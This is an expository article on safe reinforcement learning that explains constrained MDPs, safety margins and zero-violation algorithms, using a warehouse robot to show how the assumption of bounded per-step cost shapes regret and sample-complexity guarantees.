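# Safe reinforcement learning and the assumption that violations are bounded

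## What does safe reinforcement learning promise, and what is a bounded violation?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a number, the reward, that measures how well the action served the task. Its errors are harmless in a board game or a simulator, but on a road or a factory floor they can wreck equipment and injure people. Safe reinforcement learning is the part of the field that tries to limit such errors. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define it as learning policies that maximise expected reward in problems where the system must also perform reasonably or respect safety constraints during learning, deployment or both.

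Theorems in safe reinforcement learning typically guarantee that, with high probability, the agent gets nearly as much reward as the best policy that meets the constraints, while its total violation is small or zero. These guarantees require an assumption about how bad a single mistake can be. Liaw and Plaut (2025) observe in *Learning When Not to Learn* that nearly all theory of sequential decisions treats every error as recoverable, for example by assuming that rewards are bounded. In safe reinforcement learning, the assumption is usually an upper bound on the cost of a single step.

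### A warehouse robot

Suppose a wheeled robot carries parcels through a warehouse where people also work. Its state at any moment is its position, its load and the people its sensors detect. Its actions are to turn, speed up, slow down or stop. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and learning means replacing one policy with a better one. Each run of the task, called an episode, starts at the loading bay and lasts 100 steps.

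The reward counts delivered parcels. Each step also has a cost between 0 and 1 for how unsafe it was: 0 with nobody near, 0.3 for passing close to someone, and 1 for bumping into them. The operator limits the expected total cost of an episode to a threshold of 10, an average of 0.1 per step. The operator's fallback policy is an old one that moves slowly along the wall. It delivers few parcels, but its expected total cost is only 5.

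Instead of using a separate cost, a designer could subtract a penalty from the reward for each bump, but would then have to decide how many parcels a bump is worth. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, note that such a weighted sum needs tuning and does not guarantee that the agent will meet the constraint.

### The constrained Markov decision process

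The formal model behind the example is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a horizon L (the number of steps in an episode) and a transition function P(x′ | x, a), the probability that action a in state x leads to state x′. "Markov" means that this probability depends on the present state and action alone, whatever came before. To these the model adds a reward r(x, a), a cost g(x, a) and a threshold α. Write R(π) for the expected total reward of policy π over one episode, and C(π) for its expected total cost:

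C(π) = expected value of g(x₀, a₀) + g(x₁, a₁) + … + g(x_{L−1}, a_{L−1})

The problem is to maximise R(π) over all policies with C(π) ≤ α. For the robot, L is 100 and α is 10. A CMDP may have several costs, each with its own threshold, and a policy must meet every threshold.

In the learning version of the problem the agent knows the states, the actions, L and α, but neither P nor g. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, use what has become a common set-up: the agent picks a policy at the start of each episode, follows it to the end, and observes costs only for the state–action pairs it visited. It never finds out what the other aisle would have cost. (They work with losses to minimise where others have rewards to maximise, and they let the losses change arbitrarily between episodes. The costs come from one fixed, unknown distribution.)

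The expected cost C(π) is linear in q(x, a), the expected number of times per episode that a policy takes action a in state x. These numbers add up to L, and C(π) is the sum of q(x, a) · g(x, a) over all state-action pairs. Someone who knew P, r and g could therefore solve a small CMDP by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear limits. Linearity also means that choosing at random between policies averages their expected costs. If one route has an expected cost of 6 and a faster one 14, a robot that tosses a fair coin between them at the start of each episode has an expected cost of 10, which meets the constraint.

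The meaning of the constraint depends on what the designer puts into g. If g counts near passes and light bumps, a total of 10 is a sensible allowance. Kushwaha and colleagues also describe a cost that is 1 when the agent enters a failure state, such as a crash or a patient's death, and 0 otherwise. The expected total is then essentially the probability of failure, so a threshold of 10 would allow any policy, and the designer would want 0.001 or less.

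### From Altman to the current surveys

The model predates its use in learning. Eitan Altman set out the theory in 1999 for engineering problems in which one controller must manage several quantities at once, such as delay and throughput in a network. His theory also covered unbounded costs. Kushwaha and colleagues credit him with the result that a finite CMDP has an optimal policy that stays the same over time, though it may have to randomise among actions.

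As late as 2015, the CMDP was one approach among many. García and Fernández listed the constrained criterion as one of four ways to change what the agent optimises. The other three were to judge a policy by its worst outcome, to trade expected reward against a measure of risk, and to borrow criteria from finance. Other methods kept the objective and changed how the agent explores, using demonstrations, a teacher's advice or a risk measure.

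The constrained criterion then became more common, and in 2026 Kushwaha and colleagues called the CMDP the prevalent formalism. Wachi, Shen and Sui give a technical reason in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The expected total cost has the same mathematical form as the expected total reward, so an algorithm can combine the two into one quantity with an adjustable weight and reuse the methods of ordinary reinforcement learning. In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Gu, Yang and colleagues found that most CMDP methods limit the cumulative cost and only a few limit the immediate cost. They add that a total over the whole trajectory is the natural quantity in some applications, such as resource allocation.

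Wachi and colleagues distinguish seven formulations of the constraint, and 22 of the 46 entries in their table of representative work use the expected total. Seventeen of those 22 concern agents that learn by acting in the environment, and the table lists a guarantee of safety during training for only one of them, an algorithm called DOPE. The table is a selection and omits some algorithms that have such a guarantee, but the theorems about safe learning still cover a small part of the work called safe reinforcement learning.

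### Regret and the two margins

An agent that must learn will for a while do worse than one that already knows the best policy. Regret measures the shortfall. If π* is the best policy that meets the constraint and π₁, π₂, … are the policies the agent uses in successive episodes, its regret after T episodes is

Regret(T) = (R(π*) − R(π₁)) + (R(π*) − R(π₂)) + … + (R(π*) − R(π_T))

If the best permissible policy delivers 60 parcels per episode and the fallback delivers 40, a robot that never leaves the fallback has a regret of 20 parcels per episode, or 20,000 after 1,000 episodes. Its regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes, T, because it never learns a better policy. Theorists look for regret that grows more slowly than T, typically like √T, so that the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Low regret is not evidence of safety, however, because a robot that ignores the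 threshold may deliver 70 parcels per episode and have negative regret.

At the start the agent has no data on which routes are dangerous, so safety from the first episode has to come from outside. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, cite a result by Bernasconi and colleagues from 2022: without further assumptions, no algorithm can combine sublinear regret with safety in every episode, even in bandit problems, where there is a single state and an episode is one step long. Hence the fallback policy. The agent knows this policy in advance and knows that its expected cost β lies strictly below α. The difference is the safety margin:

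d = α − β

For the robot, d = 10 − 5 = 5. With several constraints, d is the smallest of the differences. Stradi and colleagues argue that the assumption is mild because real applications often have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint. That is plausible for a robot that can stand still in its bay, but less so for a machine that is already moving fast.

The fallback need not be the safest policy. The Slater margin ρ is the largest margin that any policy can achieve, even if no one has found that policy. If the lowest expected cost of any route through the warehouse is 2, then ρ is 8. In general, 0 < d ≤ ρ ≤ L. The agent knows d from the start but does not know ρ. Both margins affect how fast it can learn. Zuo and Stradi prove that the best achievable regret under safety in every episode is of order √T/ρ + 1/(dρ), leaving aside logarithmic factors and the other features of the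 problem, so this regret grows as either margin shrinks. Whether a margin is small also depends on the length of the episode, and Zuo and Stradi divide by L when they compare CMDPs with one-step problems. By that measure, the robot's margin of 5 is 0.05.

### Four ways to count violations

A safety guarantee has to specify what counts as a violation and whether good behaviour can offset one. Suppose the robot uses a policy with expected cost 15 in one episode, then the fallback, with expected cost 5, in the next.

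| Guarantee | What it limits | The robot's two episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Signed total | The sum of all differences from the threshold, with credit for episodes below it | 5 − 5 = 0: no violation |
| Positive total | The sum of all excesses, with no credit | 5 + 0 = 5 |
| Every episode | The expected cost of each episode's policy | The first episode breaks it |
| Every step | The cost of each single step | Depends on the steps: with a limit of 0.3, one bump breaks it |

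Stradi and colleagues object to the signed total because it lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones. They point out that in driving, avoiding a collision does not repair an earlier crash. They therefore use the positive total, which adds up max(0, C(π) − α) over the episodes. Depending on the theorem, this sum may grow more slowly than the number of episodes or stay below a constant.

The strictest episode-level requirement is zero violation, which means that with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the agent ever uses has C(π) ≤ α. The designer chooses a small value for δ. Because C(π) is an expected cost, a single episode under a permitted policy can still have a total cost above 10.

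Limits on every step suit requirements that must hold at each step, not just on average. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that may let go of a glass only once it rests on a stable surface, where one mistake ends the task. They also separate methods that are safe throughout training from those that are safe only once learning has settled; the word "safe" in a title can mean either. Measuring violations at each step does not guarantee that there are none. The algorithm in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) begins by treating every action as safe and rules actions out as it gathers data on unsafe states. Its theorem limits the total step-wise violation, some of which occurs while the agent is learning what is unsafe.

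### The two meanings of "bounded violation"

The phrase "bounded violation" has two uses in this literature, and they refer to quite different things.

In one use, bounded violation is an assumption about the world. Liaw and Plaut find that zero-violation results in work that learns constraints with a safe fallback generally rest on the assumptions that the violation on each time step is bounded and that the fallback meets the constraints with a known amount of slack. In a CMDP, each step's cost lies in a range whose maximum, B, is called the cost bound and is usually scaled to 1. With B = 1, the total cost of the robot's 100-step episode cannot exceed 100, and no policy can exceed the threshold by more than 90.

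Wachi and colleagues put the assumption in a footnote, where they let the cost lie between 0 and 1 "without loss of generality". This is right if costs have a finite maximum. If the worst step in the warehouse had a cost of 1,000, the operator could divide every cost by 1,000. The threshold would fall to 0.01 and the margin to 0.005, so the regret bounds would get much worse, but the theorems would still hold. If costs have no finite maximum, the assumption does lose generality, because dividing by a fixed number can't bring every cost between 0 and 1.

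The other use of "bounded" describes a result about an algorithm. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, improved on algorithms whose total violation could grow like the square root of the number of episodes. Their first algorithm achieves zero violation when the agent has a known fallback policy. Their second requires the agent to know only that a strictly safe policy exists and how far below the safety limit it stays. It keeps the total violation below a constant, however many episodes follow, and this is what they mean by "bounded". Their total is signed, so episodes below the limit can offset episodes above it, and a negative sum counts as zero. Stradi and colleagues later obtained a constant bound on the positive total, which doesn't allow this offsetting, for an agent that knows only that a strictly safe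 policy exists.

A constant bound can be very large. Suppose the robot's L is still 100 and its margin is still 5, but the warehouse has only 10 states and 2 actions. With logarithms left out and unspecified factors set to 1, the leading term in the bound by Liu and colleagues is L⁵ × 10³ × 2 / 5², or about 800 billion units of cost. A robot that bumped into somebody on every step would need almost nine billion episodes to reach that total. The figure comes from a worst-case proof, and the algorithm may do far better in practice, but the theorem establishes only that violations eventually stop accumulating.

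The result also depends on the assumption that violations are bounded. Liu and colleagues assume that the cost function takes values between 0 and 1. This range applies to the average cost of a step, and the observed cost may vary around that average with random noise, provided that large deviations are very rare. Without this range, their theorem no longer applies, because a single early episode could add any amount to the total.

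## How does a bound on the cost let an agent explore within its constraints?

A guarantee of zero violation must hold from the first episode, when the agent cannot yet know the cost of policies it has never tried. According to Liaw and Plaut, most such guarantees assume bounded violations and a fallback with known slack, which together let the agent explore aggressively with some known probability. That probability is zero if the fallback has no slack or the cost has no bound.

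### Why the fallback needs slack

*Safe Learning in Tree-Form Sequential Decision Making* (Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues, 2022) proves that an agent that must be safe in every episode generally cannot achieve sublinear regret. The paper studies agents that repeatedly go through the same tree of decisions, as a player does in a repeated game, and observe a random utility and a random cost after each episode. Sublinear regret becomes possible if the designer tolerates some violation, as long as its total grows more slowly than the number of episodes, or gives the agent a strategy known to stay strictly below the cost threshold.

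The fallback's expected cost must be strictly below the threshold to leave room for exploration. Suppose the warehouse operator supplied a fallback with an expected cost of exactly 10, equal to the threshold. If the robot tried an unknown aisle in even one episode out of a thousand, and the aisle cost more than 10, the expected cost of its mixed policy would also exceed 10, so the robot could never risk trying one. The actual fallback has an expected cost of 5, so each episode that uses it leaves an average margin of 5 for exploration.

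### The mixing rule

At the start of each episode, S-OPS (Safe Optimistic Policy Search), an algorithm by Stradi and colleagues, randomly selects one policy to run for the whole episode. With probability p it selects a candidate policy, which may earn more than the fallback but may also break the constraint. Otherwise it selects the fallback.

To choose p, S-OPS needs a pessimistic estimate w of the candidate's expected cost, a number that the true expected cost c does not exceed. Choosing at random between policies averages their expected costs, so

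expected cost of the episode = (1 − p)β + pc ≤ β + p(w − β)

The agent knows β and w. The right-hand side equals α when

p = (α − β) / (w − β)

With this p, the expected cost is at most β + (α − β) = α, whatever the value of c. If w is at or below α, S-OPS always runs the candidate. If there are several constraints, S-OPS calculates p for each and uses the smallest.

The rule can also be written as (1 − p)(α − β) = p(w − α). The left side is how far the fallback stays below the cost limit on average, and the right side is the most by which the candidate can exceed it, each weighted by the probability of running that policy.

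In the first episode the robot has no data, so it has to assume that the candidate incurs the largest possible cost at every step. Then w is L × B, which is 100 × 1 = 100, and

p = (10 − 5) / (100 − 5) = 5/95 = 1/19

Even if the candidate bumps into somebody at all 100 steps, the expected cost is 18/19 × 5 + 1/19 × 100 = 10. This calculation uses no statistics and holds for all transition probabilities and all costs between 0 and 1. But the result is an average over the coin toss, so it gives no extra protection to people nearby when the candidate runs.

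### How the probability rises with data

After every episode, S-OPS recalculates w. For each state–action pair, it takes the average cost observed so far and adds an allowance for error that shrinks as the pair is visited more often. It also assumes the least favourable transition probabilities that the data still permit, and it caps the result at 100. As w falls, the robot can run the candidate more often: in one episode out of ten when w is 55, one out of five when w is 30, one out of two when w is 15, and every episode once w reaches 10. Because of the cap, the probability of running the candidate never falls below 1 in 19, so the robot keeps collecting data on policies it does not yet know to be safe.

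S-OPS selects candidates optimistically. It considers every policy that would meet the constraint if costs were as low as the data permit, and favours those that seem to earn the most. It can therefore select an unsafe candidate at first, such as one with an expected cost of 14. As long as the estimates are sound, the candidate's w is at least 14, so the robot runs it with a probability of at most 5/9. S-OPS drops the candidate once even the optimistic estimate of its cost is above 10. Stradi and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 5δ, the expected cost stays within the threshold in every episode. The remaining 5δ covers the chance that unlucky data make the estimates wrong.

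### What happens when the cost bound rises

The 1 in 19 depends on the assumption that no step can cost more than 1. Suppose the operator realises that the robot could crush somebody against a shelf, and rates this as bad as 1,000 bumps. The threshold stays at 10 and the fallback's expected cost at 5, but B is now 1,000, so w in the first episode is 100 × 1,000 = 100,000. The table shows how this changes the probability of running an untested candidate and the robot's average wait for its first attempt, if an episode takes ten minutes.

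| Cost bound B | Pessimistic estimate w | Probability of running the candidate | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 in 19 | About 3 hours |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | About 1 in 20,000 | About 139 days |
| 1,000,000 | 100 million | About 1 in 20 million | About 380 years |
| None | Infinite | 0 | Forever |

A better fallback would help little. Even one with an expected cost of 0 would only double the slack, which, with B at a million, would raise the probability from 1 in 20 million to 1 in 10 million. If B has no finite value, then for every positive p some possible cost c would push the expected cost above 10, so the only safe choice is p = 0. The robot then always uses the fallback, and its regret grows by 20 parcels every episode.

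The mixing rule can use any reliable ceiling on the candidate's expected total cost as w, even without a bound on every step. For example, the ceiling could be calculated from an enormous cost and a proven, very small probability of incurring it. An agent that knows nothing about the candidate has no such ceiling, so it uses L × B instead.

The operator cannot avoid the problem by choosing a small B. If B stays at 1 but a step can cost 1,000, the robot runs its first candidate with probability 1/19, and the expected cost may be as high as 18/19 × 5 + 1/19 × 100,000, or about 5,268. The theorem does not cover this case, and the algorithm would not reveal the mistake before the high-cost step occurs.

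### Why rescaling changes nothing

Most papers scale costs so that B equals 1, but this doesn't remove the problem, because scaling also shrinks the threshold and the margin. In the warehouse with B = 1,000, scaling brings w in the first episode back to 100, and the probability becomes (0.01 − 0.005) / (100 − 0.005), which is still about 1 in 20,000.

In general, dividing by B turns the probability into ((α − β)/B) / (L − β/B), which equals the value before rescaling, (α − β) / (LB − β). In a paper that assumes costs between 0 and 1, a severe worst case therefore appears as a small safety margin. If a regret bound has the form √T/d, a margin d that is 1,000 times smaller makes the bound 1,000 times larger, and the agent needs a million times as many episodes to restore the old bound on its average regret.

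### OptPess-LP: the fallback first, then cautious detours

Liu and colleagues had taken a different approach in 2021 with their algorithm OptPess-LP. At first it runs only the fallback, collecting data until its pessimistic estimate of the fallback's cost drops below the midpoint between β and α, which is 7.5 for the robot. From then on, it considers all policies whose pessimistic cost estimate is at most α, and uses linear programming to find the one with the highest optimistic reward estimate. The optimistic reward estimate includes a bonus for little-known state–action pairs, which draws the agent towards them, while the pessimistic cost estimate limits how often it can visit them.

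The exploration thus takes place inside a single policy. Once the fallback's estimated cost is down to 7.5, the robot has 2.5 units to spare and can spend them by taking an unfamiliar turn with a small probability. How small depends on the allowance for error. For a state–action pair that the agent has visited N times at a given step of the episode, Liu and colleagues add

(1 + L × number of states) × √(Z/N)

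to the estimated cost, where Z is a logarithmic factor. The large multiplier is there because the agent may be wrong about which state comes next, and the wrong state could lead to the maximum cost at every later step. For a pair with no visits, the formula uses N = 1. The allowance is then large but finite, and it is finite only because costs have a bound.

Allowances of this size make the first phase long. If the warehouse again has 10 states and 2 actions, δ is 0.01, and 100 billion episodes are planned, the multiplier is 1,001 and √Z is about 6.5. Even if the fallback passes through the same states at the same steps every time, the allowances for its 100 steps add up to about 650,000/√k after k episodes. The first phase lasts until this sum falls to 2.5, which takes almost 70 billion episodes, whereas S-OPS runs its first candidate after 19 episodes on average.

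An engineer would use smaller constants than the proof does, but the wait is also long in experiments. *DOPE* (2021) introduced an algorithm of the same name, which also needs a fallback. The paper compared it with two other safe algorithms, OptPess-LP and AlwaysSafe, and with OptCMDP, which does not prevent violations during learning. The test problems were a factored CMDP, whose states consist of several separate variables, and a media-streaming task. On the factored problem, the three safe algorithms had no violations in any episode, while OptCMDP had many. OptPess-LP had high regret because it used only the fallback for a long time. OptCMDP learned fastest because safety did not restrict its exploration.

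DOPE+, a later version, works with tighter estimates of both costs and rewards. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that it has zero violation with high probability. The leading term of its regret bound is

(L/d) × L^1.5 × S × √(AT)

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The factor L/d comes from the constraint. For the robot it is 100/5 = 20. If the margin is a fixed share of the episode's length, the factor does not grow as episodes get longer.

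### Learning without a known fallback

An agent with no known safe policy to fall back on cannot be safe from the first episode, but it can limit the total damage. In OptPess-PrimalDual, the second algorithm by Liu and colleagues, the agent picks the policy in each episode with the highest estimated reward minus a penalty weight times the estimated cost. The weight rises when the estimated cost is above a target, which starts below the cost threshold α and approaches it as learning proceeds. Early on, the target may be too low for any policy to meet, which only makes the weight rise faster. Because the agent uses optimistic cost estimates, it will exceed α at first. The strict target later keeps the cost below α, and in a signed total these later episodes offset the early excess.

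CV-OPS (Constant Violation Optimistic Policy Search), by Stradi and colleagues, first searches for its own fallback instead of using such offsets. One learning procedure looks for policies with low costs, while another gives extra weight to whichever constraint the agent is violating most. The search ends when the accumulated costs are too far below the thresholds for chance to explain. The new fallback is a random choice among all the policies tried so far, and with high probability its margin is at least half the Slater margin ρ. CV-OPS then runs S-OPS with this fallback, after which there are no more violations.

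The total violation stays below a constant because the number of search episodes does not depend on T and each one can exceed the threshold by at most L − α. For the robot, L − α is 90. If B were a million, a single search episode could exceed the threshold by almost 100 million.

### How regret depends on the margins

The agent may lose reward in every episode it runs the fallback, and it must run the fallback often when the margin d is small. By the balanced budget, the probability of running the fallback is at most the candidate's possible excess, w − α, divided by d. The excess shrinks as the agent learns, and Stradi and colleagues showed that the resulting regret grows like √T. For margins below 1, their bound was √T/d². In October 2026, Zuo and Stradi improved it to √T/d without changing the algorithm. They noticed that a candidate's excess matters only in proportion to how often the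 agent runs that candidate, and that the agent learns about the candidate in the same proportion.

The following table shows how the regret bounds depend on T and the two margins when costs are between 0 and 1 and the margins are at most 1. It leaves out logarithmic factors and all other features of the problem.

| Algorithm | What the agent knows at the start | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
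| OptPess-LP | A fallback with margin d | √T/d + 1/d² | None |
| DOPE+ | A fallback with margin d | √T/d + 1/d² | None |
| S-OPS | A fallback with margin d | √T/d | None |
| MA-OPS | A fallback with margin d | √T/ρ + 1/(dρ) | None |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | That some policy has margin d | √T/d for large T | Constant, with offsetting |
| CV-OPS | That some policy has a positive margin | √T/ρ² + 1/ρ⁴ | Constant, of order 1/ρ⁴ |

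MA-OPS (Margin-Adaptive Optimistic Policy Search) is Zuo and Stradi's own algorithm. It uses the given fallback to find a better one, and applies the mixing rule during the search so that every episode stays within the threshold. At each stage it optimistically estimates the largest margin any policy could have, and picks the policy that seems to achieve it. It stops searching once it has a policy whose margin is certain to be at least half that estimate, then runs S-OPS with this policy as the fallback.

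The search doesn't help the robot, because its fallback's margin of 5 is already more than half of the best possible margin, 8. It would help if the fallback had an expected cost of 9.9. The margin would then be 0.1, and the robot could run an unknown candidate only about once in 900 episodes. MA-OPS would replace that fallback with a policy whose margin is at least 4, and the robot could then run the candidate about once in 24 episodes.

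The regret of MA-OPS matches the lower bound mentioned earlier, up to logarithmic factors. Zuo and Stradi prove that bound with one-step problems that are hard to tell apart. For the term 1/(dρ), they use two actions that are both more rewarding than the fallback. One meets the constraint with margin ρ and the other breaks it, but the agent does not know which is which. Until it finds out, it can only use policies that are safe in either case, and these give the two actions a combined probability of at most about d/ρ. Each try of one of these actions yields information of order ρ², because the two actions' costs differ only slightly compared with the noise. An average episode therefore yields information of order d/ρ × ρ² = dρ. The agent needs about 1/(dρ) episodes to identify the safe action, and it loses reward in each of them.

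The term √T/ρ comes from a different pair of problems. In one, the most rewarding action has an expected cost exactly at the threshold. In the other, its expected cost is about 1/√T higher, a difference too small to detect reliably in T episodes. A safe agent must allow for the higher cost in every episode, so it has to choose less rewarding actions with probability about 1/(ρ√T). Over T episodes, this adds up to about √T/ρ.

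These lower bounds show how a higher cost bound slows every safe algorithm in the worst case. The robot's margins, divided by the length of the episode, are d = 0.05 and ρ = 0.08. In a one-step problem with these margins, 1/(dρ) is 250 episodes, ignoring constant factors. If B rises to 1,000 and the costs are rescaled to between 0 and 1, both margins shrink a thousandfold. The figure grows with the square of B, so it becomes 250 million episodes.

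The margin may matter less on ordinary problems. *DOPE* also reports runs of its algorithm with different fallbacks, and the less conservative ones led to moderately lower regret. The bounds would suggest the opposite if a less conservative fallback has a smaller margin. But such a fallback usually earns more reward when used, and the proofs don't account for this advantage. The analysis of S-OPS, for instance, counts every fallback episode as having the largest possible loss, L.

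### Is a harmless "do-nothing" policy usually available?

Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) share Stradi and colleagues' view that the fallback is a mild assumption. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, which extends zero violation to agents with several rewards, they call the assumption standard and write that a strictly safe policy is often available in practice. Their example, a rule-based driving controller that puts collision avoidance first and keeps to strict speed limits, involves more than inaction.

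The theorems only require the fallback to keep the expected cost low over a whole episode that begins at the usual start. S-OPS never changes policies within an episode, so the fallback doesn't have to rescue the agent from the middle of a dangerous manoeuvre. A robot that "does nothing" by staying in its loading bay for the whole episode meets this requirement, even if stopping suddenly in a busy aisle would be dangerous.

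Whether inaction is harmless depends on the constraint. Stradi and colleagues list applications that include bidding agents that must not exhaust their budget, recommendation systems that must not show offensive items, and vehicles that must not crash. A bidding agent can safely stop bidding and a recommender can safely show nothing, but whether a vehicle can safely stop depends on where it is. Other constraints require action. If the robot also had to bring a first-aid kit whenever somebody called for one, standing still would violate that constraint. The safety margin is the smallest margin over all constraints, so a single constraint of this kind can rule out doing nothing as a fallback.

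The agent also has to know something about the fallback's expected cost. The original analysis of S-OPS requires the exact value of β, while Zuo and Stradi need only an upper bound below α. Liu and colleagues show that the agent can start without this knowledge, as do Li and colleagues, whose agent estimates the cost cautiously and still has no violations. This works because the fallback is safe to run, so the agent can collect data on it without breaking the constraint. If the agent knows neither the fallback policy nor its cost, Li and colleagues guarantee only a constant total violation.

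But an operator who wants to show by testing that a fallback is safe needs the cost bound again. Suppose the fallback has caused no costs in testing so far, and the only danger is a crash that ends the episode. After n episodes without a crash, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that the probability of a crash is below about 3/n. If a crash costs 100, then 60 episodes without a crash, or ten hours of testing, are enough to conclude that the fallback's expected cost is below 5. If a crash costs a million, the operator needs 600,000 such episodes, which take more than 11 years, and if the cost has no bound, no number of episodes is enough.

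## Where else do the proofs and algorithms use the bound?

An operator testing a fallback and every learning agent must estimate an expected cost from a limited number of observations. S-OPS and OptPess-LP calculate their allowances for error from concentration inequalities, which are theorems about how far an average is likely to lie from the true mean. The best-known concentration inequalities assume that the observations are bounded.

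### How many observations an estimate takes

Take n independent costs, each between 0 and B. By Hoeffding's inequality, their average misses the true mean by ε or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2nε²/B²). To push this probability down to δ, the agent needs

n = B² × ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

observations. Suppose the operator wants to know the expected cost of turning into a certain aisle to within 0.01, with 95 per cent confidence. With B = 1, this takes about 18,400 turns. If the robot makes the turn once per ten-minute episode, it needs 128 days. With B = 1,000 the number is a million times larger, because the formula contains the square of B, and the robot needs about 350,000 years.

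Hoeffding's inequality has to cover the worst case, in which half the turns cost nothing and the other half cost B. A robot that crushes people does so far less often than that. Bernstein's inequality takes this into account through the variance σ², the average squared distance of the costs from their mean:

n = (2σ²/ε² + 2B/(3ε)) × ln(2/δ)

The table gives both counts for a turn whose cost is usually 0 and occasionally B. Larger accidents are proportionally rarer, so the expected cost is 0.001 in every row.

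| Cost of the accident (B) | Its probability | Observations by Hoeffding | Observations by Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 18,400 | 320 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 18.4 billion | 320,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion | 18.4 quadrillion | 320 million |

The count from Bernstein's inequality grows in proportion to B rather than B². This makes it much smaller, but the robot would still need six years for the middle row. About three quarters of the count comes from the second term, which contains B and would remain even if the variance were zero.

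The calculation also assumes that somebody knows the variance. In the middle row, there is a 73 per cent chance that 320,000 turns include no accident at all. The observed variance is then zero, and the data look the same as they would for a perfectly safe turn. An agent that estimates the variance from its own data therefore has to keep a term for the accidents it has not seen. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, use an allowance of this kind. Leaving out constants, for a state–action pair with N visits it is

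√(V × Z/N) + L × Z/N

where V is the estimated variance of the cost still to come and Z is a logarithmic factor. The L in the second term is the most that the rest of an episode can cost when B is 1. For a general cost bound it would be L × B.

### How many episodes a good policy takes

The same paper counts the episodes an agent needs before it can return a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best. This count, the sample complexity, depends on how strictly the returned policy must meet the constraint. With S states and A actions, and without logarithmic factors, its order is

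- SAL³/ε² if the policy's expected cost may exceed the threshold by up to ε
- SAL⁵/(ε²ρ²) if it may not exceed the threshold at all.

The first count matches the known lower bound for problems with no constraint, so a small tolerance makes the constraint almost free. The second is (L/ρ)² times larger. If the robot's fallback were the safest policy in existence, ρ would be 5 and the ratio would be (100/5)² = 400. With 10 states, 2 actions and an accuracy of one parcel, the formulas then give 20 million episodes with the tolerance and 8 billion without it. (With the robot's actual Slater margin of 8, the ratio is about 156.)

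The factor of 400 arises because the agent has to aim below the threshold. Liu, Li and Yang lower the threshold by ρε/(2L), which is 0.025 in this example. This reduces the reward only slightly, by at most half a parcel per episode, because a policy can meet the lower threshold by following the best permissible policy 99.5 per cent of the time and the safest one otherwise. But the agent now has to estimate expected costs to within 0.025, whereas an error of 0.5 would be acceptable if it had the tolerance. The estimates must therefore be 20 times as accurate, which takes 400 times as much data because the data needed grows with the square of the accuracy.

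Both counts assume costs between 0 and 1. If B is 1,000 and the operator rescales the costs to fit that range, ρ shrinks to 0.005 and the first count rises from 8 billion episodes to 8 quadrillion. The count with the tolerance does not contain ρ, but it also grows by a factor of a million, because a tolerance of one bump becomes 0.001 on the new scale and the formula divides by ε².

Liu, Li and Yang begin with the danger of collisions during training. Their theorem allows such collisions because the strict requirement applies to the policy the agent returns at the end. During learning, the theorem limits only the signed total of violations.

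### Lagrangian methods: a price on cost

Many algorithms, including this one and OptPess-PrimalDual, handle the constraint by putting a price on cost. The agent maximises

R(π) − λ × (C(π) − α)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the price of one unit of cost in units of reward. For the robot, it is the number of parcels that a bump is worth. A Lagrangian method adjusts this number as it goes:

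new λ = λ + η × (C(π) − α), but never below 0

Here η is the step size.

If a strictly safe policy exists, there is a limit to how large the right Lagrange multiplier (the penalty per unit of cost) can be. In a CMDP, strong duality guarantees a multiplier λ* at which no policy's penalized score, its reward minus λ* times (cost minus threshold), exceeds the reward of the best permissible policy. The robot's best permissible policy delivers 60 parcels. Its fallback delivers 40 and stays 5 units below the threshold, so it scores 40 + 5λ*. This can't exceed 60, so λ* is at most 4 parcels per unit of cost. For a robot that delivers at most one parcel per step, the same argument with the safest policy gives the general limit L/ρ, or 12.5 here. Proofs use this limit to cap the multiplier. The cap has to grow as the Slater margin shrinks, and with no margin there may be no finite multiplier that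 works.

The cost bound determines how far the price can move in one update. Before each episode, the algorithm by Liu, Li and Yang alternates many times between finding the best policy at the current price and correcting the price, then runs a random mixture of the policies it found. With n rounds and a cap of U, the step size is U/(L√n). The excess C(π) − α is never larger than L when B is 1, so no round moves the price by more than U/√n. If a step could cost B, the excess could reach L × B, and the step size would have to be B times smaller to keep the same limit on each move. These rounds take place inside the agent's estimated model, so they take computing time but put nobody at risk. In the example with ρ = 5, the theorem requires about 1.6 billion rounds per episode, ignoring constants.

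In deep reinforcement learning, where the policy is a neural network, an algorithm usually updates the Lagrange multiplier, the weight it puts on constraint violations, only after trying the new policy, so the step size of the update affects how long unsafe behaviour lasts. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tested a Lagrangian method with step sizes of 0.001 and 0.01 and found that the larger one worked better. They explain that if the step is too small, the multiplier rises too slowly to enforce the constraint, and if it is too large, the algorithm overcorrects and becomes too cautious.

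A higher cost bound makes it harder to avoid both errors. Suppose the robot's policy exceeds the threshold by 5 units. With a step size of 0.01, the price rises by 0.05 per update and reaches 4 after 80 updates. If B is 1,000, one policy close to the worst case, with a total cost of almost 100,000, would raise the price by about 1,000 parcels per unit in a single update. The robot would then take the safest route, regardless of how many parcels it delivers. That route is only 8 units below the threshold, so the price would take more than 12,000 updates to come back down. A step size a thousand times smaller would prevent the jump, but the ordinary excess of 5 units would persist for 80,000 updates.

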